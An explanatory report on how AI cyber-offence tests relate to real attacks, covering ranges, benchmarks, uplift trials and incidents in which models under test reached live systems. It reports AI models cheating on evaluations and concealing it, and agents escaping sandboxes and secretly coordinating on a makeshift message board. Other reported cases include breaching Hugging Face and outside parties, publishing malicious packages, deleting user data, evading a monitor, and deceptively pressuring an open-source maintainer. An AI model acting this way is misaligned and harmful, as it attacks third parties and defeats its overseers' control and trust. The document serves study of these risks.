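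Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the institute built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that the NCSC helped review the security architecture. The company keeps its corporate, management and research systems in three separate groups, each with its own accounts and permissions, so an intruder who takes over the corporate group does not automatically control the research group. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and automated protection software runs on the machines.

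The agent started on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems. The testers gave it only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research group.

The main difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that nobody planted a way into Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report, describes a network whose designers had considered likely attacks and put the design through a security review. An agent had to find a weakness that the builders had missed. If every model had repeatedly failed, that might have shown only that the network was secure, whereas the testers know that The Last Ones has a solution.

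The institute tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Both Astra models completed the task, so it was possible, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures reflect its own limits under these conditions.

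Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Several headlines used that time, including Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), but a typical run took about three times as long. Comparing the two Astra models, which OpenAI released about two months apart, is more informative. The newer model's median time was 64% lower and its median cost was 61% lower.

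An agent with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so twelve successes out of twelve don't establish that the model would always succeed. But the result rules out unreliability like that of Mythos Preview on an easier network in April. Shanklin said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer".

The agents also worked in ways the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges, Zorz reports. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute took this as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. The behaviour also fits the test's design, because Zero Energy had no planted route that an agent could complete by recognising a familiar kind of flaw at each step.

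Three conditions limit what the result means:

- **The models' cyber safeguards were off.** As in other capability tests, the results don't describe the public versions.
- **Nobody was defending the network.** The protection software ran automatically, but no security team or AI system investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. In April the institute had said it wanted ranges with both stronger security and real-time defence, and Zero Energy has only the stronger security. A median run of 15 hours would have given a real team a long time to notice something.
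- **The agents had a better starting position than the testers intended.** A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing hosts.

The router error matters most for judging a whole attack, because it meant GPT-6.2 Astra didn't have to get in from the internet. The runs are strong evidence that the model can take over a hardened network once it can reach the inside, but much weaker evidence that it could have got there from the internet.

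Zorz lists some smaller ways the simulation differed from an ordinary company's network. The institute had turned off one set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines had only the security updates available before September 2026. Zero Energy's network was small, with no cloud login services, real users or ageing systems. These differences don't all help the agent, because careless users and forgotten old machines often give intruders their easiest way in.

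Better tools, larger budgets or a human steering the agent might still improve the result, and the institute did not measure uplift.

The NCSC responded on the day of publication with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which Peter Haigh argued that the progress of the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the agency's advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

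The router error is one reason to expose less to the internet. Zero Energy tested what happens after the outer defences have failed, so it gives no reason to think that those defences are useless. Faster updates protect against flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, but they would do less against an agent that finds its own way through a carefully designed network.

### AgentCyberRange

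UK AISI's ranges are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat its tests. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) provides a set of ranges that anyone can download and run. Its results look much less alarming than UK AISI's. The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks.

The web tasks cover 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Some were already public, some were zero-days when the researchers found them, and the researchers planted 36. The agent receives only the application's address and has to find and exploit as many of them as it can. A program confirms that each exploit had a real effect, then checks that the agent used the part of the application where the listed vulnerability is.

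Post-exploitation is what an intruder does after gaining a foothold. In this test, the agent receives the address of an entry point to one of eight company-like networks and tries to take over as much of it as possible. The networks contain 156 internal hosts, 113 of them decoys. Markers on the target machines show whether the agent got in and whether it gained an ordinary user's access or full control. Some networks have antivirus software, honeypots (fake services meant to expose intruders) or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

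The gap between 31.7% and Zero Energy's perfect score has several causes, the most obvious being the difference in models. GPT-5.5 came out about five months before GPT-6 Astra. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones only two or three times in ten, so it was not a reliable attacker there either.

Time limits are another large part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues stopped every task after two hours and capped actions at 150 for web tasks and 500 for post-exploitation. All of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a two-hour limit would have cut its score from 12 out of 12 to zero.

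The scores also measure different things. The Last Ones and Zero Energy each have one goal, and an agent can ignore everything that doesn't lead there. AgentCyberRange gives credit for covering the whole target. An agent that broke into a web application through one of its ten listed vulnerabilities would score 10%, even if that vulnerability was serious and breaking in was all most intruders would want. Agents also found some unlisted vulnerabilities, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image generators and similar tools, but the scoring program gives no credit for these.

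The 16.1% and 31.7% are averages over three runs, which also lowers them. Counting a task as solved if any run succeeded raises them to 28.2% and 43.9%, which is closer to what a persistent attacker could expect.

Some of the failures do reflect missing skill. GPT-5.5's web score doubled when Liu and colleagues told it which pages were vulnerable and what type of flaw each had, so much of its difficulty lay in finding the right part of the application. It detected 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Even with the hints, it scored only 33.0% on the web tasks.

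Hints helped less inside the networks. A map of the network made little difference to several agents, and detailed information about the weaknesses raised GPT-5.5's score to 46.3%. Agents spent much of their effort on machines with nothing to exploit. After taking over a machine, they often failed to search it for passwords that would have opened the next one. When Liu and colleagues gave hard cases to PentestGPT-V2, a specialised hacking agent, it failed in the same way.

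These weaknesses may not have lasted. Six months later, the Astra models did combine what they learned on different machines on Zero Energy. But AgentCyberRange does not include attacks on the Windows account systems central to Zero Energy, and nobody has published the Astra models' results on AgentCyberRange. The two sets of scores therefore can't show how much of the improvement would also appear there.

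AgentCyberRange also provides early evidence of how agents handle defenses. When antivirus software removed an agent's malicious file, the agent could often alter the file and recover its foothold. But agents repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which could have led a real security team to them.

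## What do the scores say about real attacks?

Nobody monitors The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a 32-step attack, so an agent that sets off every alarm gets the same score as one that leaves no trace. A real company might notice the noisy agent within minutes and lock it out. Some differences between tests and real attacks make models look more dangerous than they are, others make them look safer, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

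### What most tests leave out

In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that, unlike a well-defended company, the institute's ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy later added defensive tools but not active defenders.

Tests that leave out defenders tend to overstate how well an agent would do in a real attack. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each of 32 steps. An agent that always finishes the range would reach the end unnoticed only 19% of the time. But a team that notices an intruder still has to respond in time to stop it. CyberScoop describes a real compromise, from an Anthropic threat report, that went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a team that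 read its alerts the next morning would have been little help.

Agents that aren't penalized for setting off alerts also have no reason to work quietly, so the warnings they left in AgentCyberRange's logs don't prove that they are unable to do so. Separate tests of stealth are better evidence. In Irregular's suite of single-skill challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 52% on evading detection. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 51% on evasion. If stealth has stalled while other skills improve, tests that ignore it will increasingly overstate new models' ability to carry out real attacks.

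*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) was an early attempt to include an opponent. It had agents attack and defend at the same time, under rules meant to keep the defended services running. Unlike tests of attack alone, contests like this can also measure how AI helps defenders.

CTFs also leave out unclear goals, since the agent is told that there is a flag and that finding it ends the task. SC Media reports a comparison of an agent and a human analyst investigating suspicious activity on a real system, using models from 2025. The agent worked for an hour and used its tools about 500 times without finding the weakness. The human found it and got full access in about five minutes. The researchers concluded that agents could do offensive work cheaply when they had enough direction and a clear target.

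Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes the same pattern in late 2025. Models were good at choosing the next command but bad at strategy. They lost track of the network, drifted away from the goal or persisted with approaches that weren't working. The long runs on Zero Energy suggest that some of this has since improved. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported in May 2026 that people using the newest models in real environments might still need considerable expertise.

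Clear goals in a test therefore make an agent working alone look more capable than it is. The bias is much smaller when a competent criminal directs the agent, because the criminal can supply the goal and redirect the agent when it gets stuck. A fixed target can even make the score too low, because an agent in a test has to keep attacking the target it was given, while a thief who only wants money can abandon a difficult company and try the next one.

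Most tests also have a known solution. The testers planted a flaw or chose one from a public catalogue, so the agent can assume that a way in exists. A real intruder may spend days on software that has no usable flaw. A known solution therefore inflates scores, but a failure is harder to interpret without one. This would have been a problem on Zero Energy if every model had failed.

### Public answers, cheating and refusals

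Scores can also be wrong as measurements of the skill under test, before anyone tries to infer a risk from them.

A model may recall a published solution instead of working it out, as Astra may have done on ExploitBench. Irregular notes that the best Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, and that Cybench's maintainers had lowered some older results because of memorization. But memorization can't explain the whole rise, because scores on Irregular's private hard challenges also rose, staying near zero until mid-2025 and reaching roughly 60% by late autumn.

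Cheating also raises scores. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber tests had tried to cheat. CyberScoop lists the five models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview and three versions of GPT. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models used shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules prohibited. They did not reliably admit this when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so testers who rely on asking models or reading their reasoning will miss cases.

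If an agent passed a seventh of its runs by cheating, a reported success rate of 70% could mean an honest rate as low as 56%. As with the unintended exploits on ExploitGym, this difference matters more for comparing models than for judging how dangerous they are.

Refusals and small budgets make tests understate risk, as the results on ExploitGym and The Last Ones showed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that tests also understate risk when an agent fails at something that a human attacker working with it could easily handle. Outside groups have also reportedly got better results from some models than the tests before release did, by building better tools around them.

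A model's refusals are sometimes easy to get around. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the attempt a few times. AISI still thinks its results slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Practitioners know there is a gap between benchmark scores and real attacks. David Slater's company Armadin, which sells AI-run security testing, built agents that beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). But Slater told Axios that testers were measuring "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities".

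### FrontierCyber: real systems with nothing planted

One response is to test models on real systems instead of artificial targets. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses phones and routers, as well as databases and other widely used software, generally with their usual defences. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the agent where to look.

Each challenge specifies an environment (the system under attack), an objective (a concrete result, such as reading a phone's contacts) and a configuration (the agent's starting access, tools and budget). The agent can take any route to the objective, and it proves success by retrieving a hidden value that it couldn't otherwise reach. Irregular also places markers that reveal partial progress. For example, a web browser shouldn't be able to tell which other apps are on a phone, so testers install an app with a unique name. If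 that name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably found a leak.

Since nobody knows the solution in advance, nobody knows how hard a challenge is either. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the software's complexity and the strength of its defences, then revises its view after seeing what models do. Its comparison of two OpenAI models on the same set of 226 challenges gave these success rates:

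| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 challenges in total and Sol solved 34. The difficulty labels look unreliable, because Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. The results are decent evidence that Astra is the stronger model, but much weaker evidence of its ability to break into difficult real targets.

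Scores from different dates aren't comparable either. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%. It later solved 15% of the set in the table, with no new release of Sol in between. Irregular changes the challenges as software changes, and a challenge can become easier when someone publishes a flaw. For these reasons, Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark at the same time.

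The individual successes are stronger evidence of real-world ability than the scores. Astra found a zero-day in a widely used open-source database, which also affected the latest release, and used it to run its own code on the server. It also ran code through a zero-day in a common browser, but the testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox for that challenge, so a complete attack would have needed another flaw. Sol had earlier found a different kind of database zero-day. Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would typically take several days to find and exploit it.

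In another challenge, Sol noticed a fix that developers had added to the target's public source code 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the flaw. Sol worked out how to exploit it and reached the objective within five hours of the fix appearing, four days before the corrected version shipped. This run doesn't reliably test whether Sol can discover flaws, because the fix effectively revealed this one, but it is very good evidence about real attacks, since any attacker can read the same public code.

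Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Astra has since taken over Zero Energy, which UK AISI also calls hardened, so the word covers very different levels of protection. FrontierCyber doesn't show how Astra would do against people trying to stop it. Irregular describes a requirement to avoid alerts and monitoring as a possible addition to the test.

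### RAND's trial with people

Tests of an agent working alone also leave out the person using it. UK AISI commissioned RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, to measure uplift directly in a randomised trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants who attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI, and the other half were in control groups without it. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds, including some experience in security.

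The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks building towards a complete attack. The chains covered network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours. Those with AI used it as a chatbot, so they had to ask for help, understand the answer and carry out the steps themselves. The models, all available in August 2025, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

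AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

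The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 40 with AI and 40 without. If around 30% of them completed a chain, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about plus or minus 20 points. An 18-point gain would then be compatible with no effect or with a gain of more than 30 points. The harder chains are even less informative about uplift, because almost everyone failed them, with or without AI.

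AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going, with less evidence that it helped at every later step. Refusals reduced the benefit. Half the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Because participants used public models with their restrictions, the results are appropriate for assessing ordinary misuse but probably understate what someone with an unrestricted model could do.

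It remains unclear whether AI helps beginners more than experts. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a competition with 1,078 teams, of which 120 used AI agents. Elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Teams weren't randomly assigned agents, so those that used them may have differed in other ways. But agents are also a different technology from chatbots, and expertise may help more in directing an agent than in asking a chatbot for basic instructions.

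### The same challenges with agents

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), four weeks later. In the follow-up, the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only minimally, to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

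Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people without security expertise can now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code. They inferred this from running the agents themselves and did not recruit another group of novices. The inference is reasonable because the operators had little to do, but a real novice might still choose a bad target, misread a failure or give up.

One agent also built on progress another model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real systems that are not fully cleaned up after an attack. It is also a small flaw in the test, because that agent didn't start from the same position as the human participants.

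The follow-up used newer models and also had an agent, rather than a person, carry out the attack. Participants in the trial could fail because they misunderstood an answer, made a typing mistake or became discouraged. A better chatbot would have removed only some of those problems, while an agent removes nearly all of them. The trial's modest result largely reflected how well people could use advice, so it was unlikely to hold for a tool that acts by itself.

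Trials with people are also slow, because researchers have to choose the models, recruit participants, run the sessions and analyse the results. More than nine months passed between August 2025 and the trial's publication. At UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that the best models could complete would have roughly quadrupled in that time, even before the jump with Mythos Preview.

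But the control group's results in such a trial date more slowly, because they show how people perform without AI, and a new model doesn't change that. Future researchers could keep that baseline and repeat only the AI half, as long as the participants and challenges remain comparable. Researchers also have reason to measure people and agents separately, since neither result in the trial would have predicted the other.

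Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They accept that this would make tests much more complex and expensive, and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill, because an average agent could look formidable against a poor defence team.

### Which stage of an attack does AI make cheaper?

Google DeepMind proposed another way to connect scores to real attacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argued that the main danger was that AI could sharply reduce the time, money or expertise needed for stages of an attack that had previously required a lot of it.

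Suppose an attack on the bakery costs $60,000: $5,000 to research the company, $50,000 to build an exploit and $5,000 for everything else. Making the research free would cut the total by only 8%. An AI model that made the exploit 90% cheaper would cut it by 75%, to $15,000, and many more criminals could afford the attack. A test of exploit building would therefore be much more informative than a test of research, even if the model was better at research.

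The framework applies this reasoning in four steps:

1. Choose a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists choose a basket of goods to measure inflation. Rodriguez and colleagues settled on seven types, drawing on more than 12,000 instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks, meaning the stages that cost attackers most. The evidence came from records of real breaches and from experts' cost estimates.
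3. Test the model on tasks that match those bottlenecks.
4. Estimate how much cheaper the model makes each stage, and hence where defenders should concentrate.

For the third step, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 private challenges from Pattern Labs, a company now called Irregular. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental version of a small Google model, solved 11 of them. It solved 40% of the tasks that involved staying hidden and covering tracks, but only 6.25% of those that involved exploiting vulnerabilities. The published results were mostly success rates, with a rough map of possible savings by stage, so the framework did not estimate the cost of an attack.

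Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that models at the time mainly added speed and scale, and warned that testers were neglecting evasion. That warning has held up better than their ranking of the model's skills. In 2025, the model scored higher on evasion than on exploitation, whereas Astra now scores far higher on exploitation. The scores aren't directly comparable because the challenges differ, but the older model often failed at exploitation because it relied on generic strategies. Newer agents seem less limited in this way, since the Astra models designed their own experiments on Zero Energy. Assessments of models' bottlenecks need regular updating, as do trials with people.

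Several later projects share this approach, though they may not derive from the framework. Anthropic sorted real misuse of its models by stage over two six-month periods and found attackers shifting from using AI to get into systems, for example through phishing, to using it inside systems they had already entered. This evidence covers only misuse that Anthropic detected. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model carried out every stage against a real network. The consultancy uses its results to argue for faster investment in AI for attack and defence, a market in which it has an interest.

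Tests that score each stage of an attack separately can miss a model's ability to connect the stages. Anthropic gave the highest possible risk score to an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025, although the attackers used only about as many techniques as medium-risk groups. Unlike those groups, they used an agent that linked the stages. The same model could have been rated fairly ordinary if each stage had been tested alone.

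The most ambitious successor estimates harm in money. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine types of attack. Each model combines four factors:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

If AI raised each of the four factors by half, expected harm would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how scores on Cybench and another benchmark, BountyBench, would change each factor in one of the risk models. For the wider set, they used language models to simulate experts. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI available at the time raised the estimated harm. No single factor was responsible for most of the increase.

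The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of harm than about the chance of success. A cyber test most directly helps estimate the chance of success, so even a perfect test would leave the largest uncertainties unresolved. The risk models also need a benchmark on which AI can still improve, and the best AI models have since reached the top of Cybench's scale.

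## What happened when models under test reached real systems?

In the first seven months of 2026, AI models taking cybersecurity tests targeted real people and organisations in at least six separate incidents. No person had chosen these targets. The systems involved were live and had whatever defences their owners had set up, so the incidents give some evidence of how well test scores predict performance in real attacks, although nobody designed them to measure that.

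Most of what is known comes from three testers:

| Tester | When | What failed | What the models reached | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May to July | A sandbox with no direct internet connection | Hugging Face, several outside accounts and OpenAI's own research network | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic (four incidents) | From January | Isolation from the internet, which a mistake had left open | Systems belonging to four outside parties | Anthropic, while searching old records |
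| UK AISI | 25 to 28 July | Nothing broke: internet access was deliberate, with no live monitoring of the agents | An open-source project and several people online | UK AISI's security team |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for publishing and downloading AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the activity to a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both models ran without the usual safeguards.

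The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could reach an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet. They found a zero-day in that service and used it to get out. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it was relying on another company's software to have no undiscovered flaws.

### Warning signs from May onwards

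Agents had already escaped in May, before the July escape. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent that needed the internet to finish a spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach it through the package service. Four days later another agent left a note on the service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, using the software delivery service as a message board even though they were supposed to work alone. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and other agents online without permission.

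The clearest warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the service on 26 June, and they kept using it until 4 July, when their traffic knocked it offline.

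The outage led to a proper investigation, and on 5 July responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down and cancelled the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect, because the people leading the response did not realise the board existed or why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet.

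OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI would probably have started other evaluations. Resuming it on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, various people at the company had seen agents reach the internet, send each other unauthorised messages and take over a shared server, but nobody in charge had connected these observations.

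### What the agents reached

The agents broke into Hugging Face between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, which run the live service, and took full control of at least one. They collected credentials for other production systems, gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They altered one private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but the change never went into use. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one.

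Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets and apps, and says the company checked the software it distributes and found it clean. This matters a lot to the incident's severity, because tampered downloads could have spread the attack to Hugging Face's users.

At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, an independent AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives their count of about 1,200 agents that sent 70,000 messages on the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. OpenAI had first reported that the agents were after the test's answers, but the two groups found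 that the agents could already produce them.

The incident also harmed third parties. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used credentials already exposed online to enter four accounts, each on a different service. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. The later technical report also describes the takeover of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's own platform was unaffected.

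The agents also attacked OpenAI, gaining administrator access to part of its research infrastructure on 19 July. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In a separate run that day, another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. The cleanup required removing 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

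### Who detected what

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, through monitoring that uses language models to sort important security alerts from routine ones. The company removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had a record of more than 17,000 events and knew that the attacker was a swarm of AI agents, but not which model they ran on.

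OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials on the research network, and staff began stopping ExploitGym runs. They still had no reason to link this activity to the Hugging Face breach.

The link emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

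OpenAI's announcement credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion into its own systems several days earlier. Hugging Face's investigation made it easier for OpenAI to learn how far its agents had gone. OpenAI began shutting down the runs almost eight weeks after agents first got online.

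In August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve internal documents.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. When it found signs of internet access that same day, it stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, and it found a fourth in August.

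All four took place in capture-the-flag environments built by Irregular. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and didn't specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic explained in July that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, so the Claude models did not need a zero-day to get out. Checking every connection beforehand or watching the runs live could have exposed the mistake, but neither company had done enough checking or monitoring.

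The first incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its assigned target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's test setup prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into an outside party's machine and gained administrator access. There it collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

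Irregular's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag in the exercise, discovered the real company's web application and attacked it. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely for its September assessment, the model downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. The July report had mentioned access to several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic then considered the most serious impact of the three incidents, but not the deletion.

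Claude Mythos 5 harmed a company that was not its target. While trying to reach a fictional target, it published malicious code on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. However, one of these systems leaked its owner's credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

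The remaining incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down after 24 hours, as scheduled, while the model was still working on it. The model searched for the target elsewhere, scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one outside company's systems. It then recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. It was the only model to end its attack for that reason.

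Nobody recognised any of these attacks for what they were at the time. When Anthropic published its July report, it had made contact with two of the first three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed another set that also had internet access. Staff found that set while gathering records for METR's independent review.

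Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, written records of what its models had done, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has not overlooked another attack on the same scale, since the search independently found all four known cases, but it is not conclusive, because AI reviewers can be misled. In a separate check, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it also considered the models'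 behaviour misaligned.

### UK AISI: internet access by design

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, in 122 runs with seven models. The agents needed the internet to download tools, and the institute wanted to see what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. It did not specifically tell them not to use the internet for anything else or deceive people, because it had not previously seen a clear need for such instructions.

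Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that were outside the test's scope and directed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent rather than separate attacks.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, and used several fake identities to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When the proposal was challenged in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

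The same agent also sent real people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One person suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. In other cases, the agent planted instructions for other AI systems to find and follow.

Some agents in the test also helped one another. One left messages on a public website offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had built their message board inside the company's own network.

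UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and its agents did not try to break out of the sandbox into the institute's other systems. But it judged that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding and failed because people were careful. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

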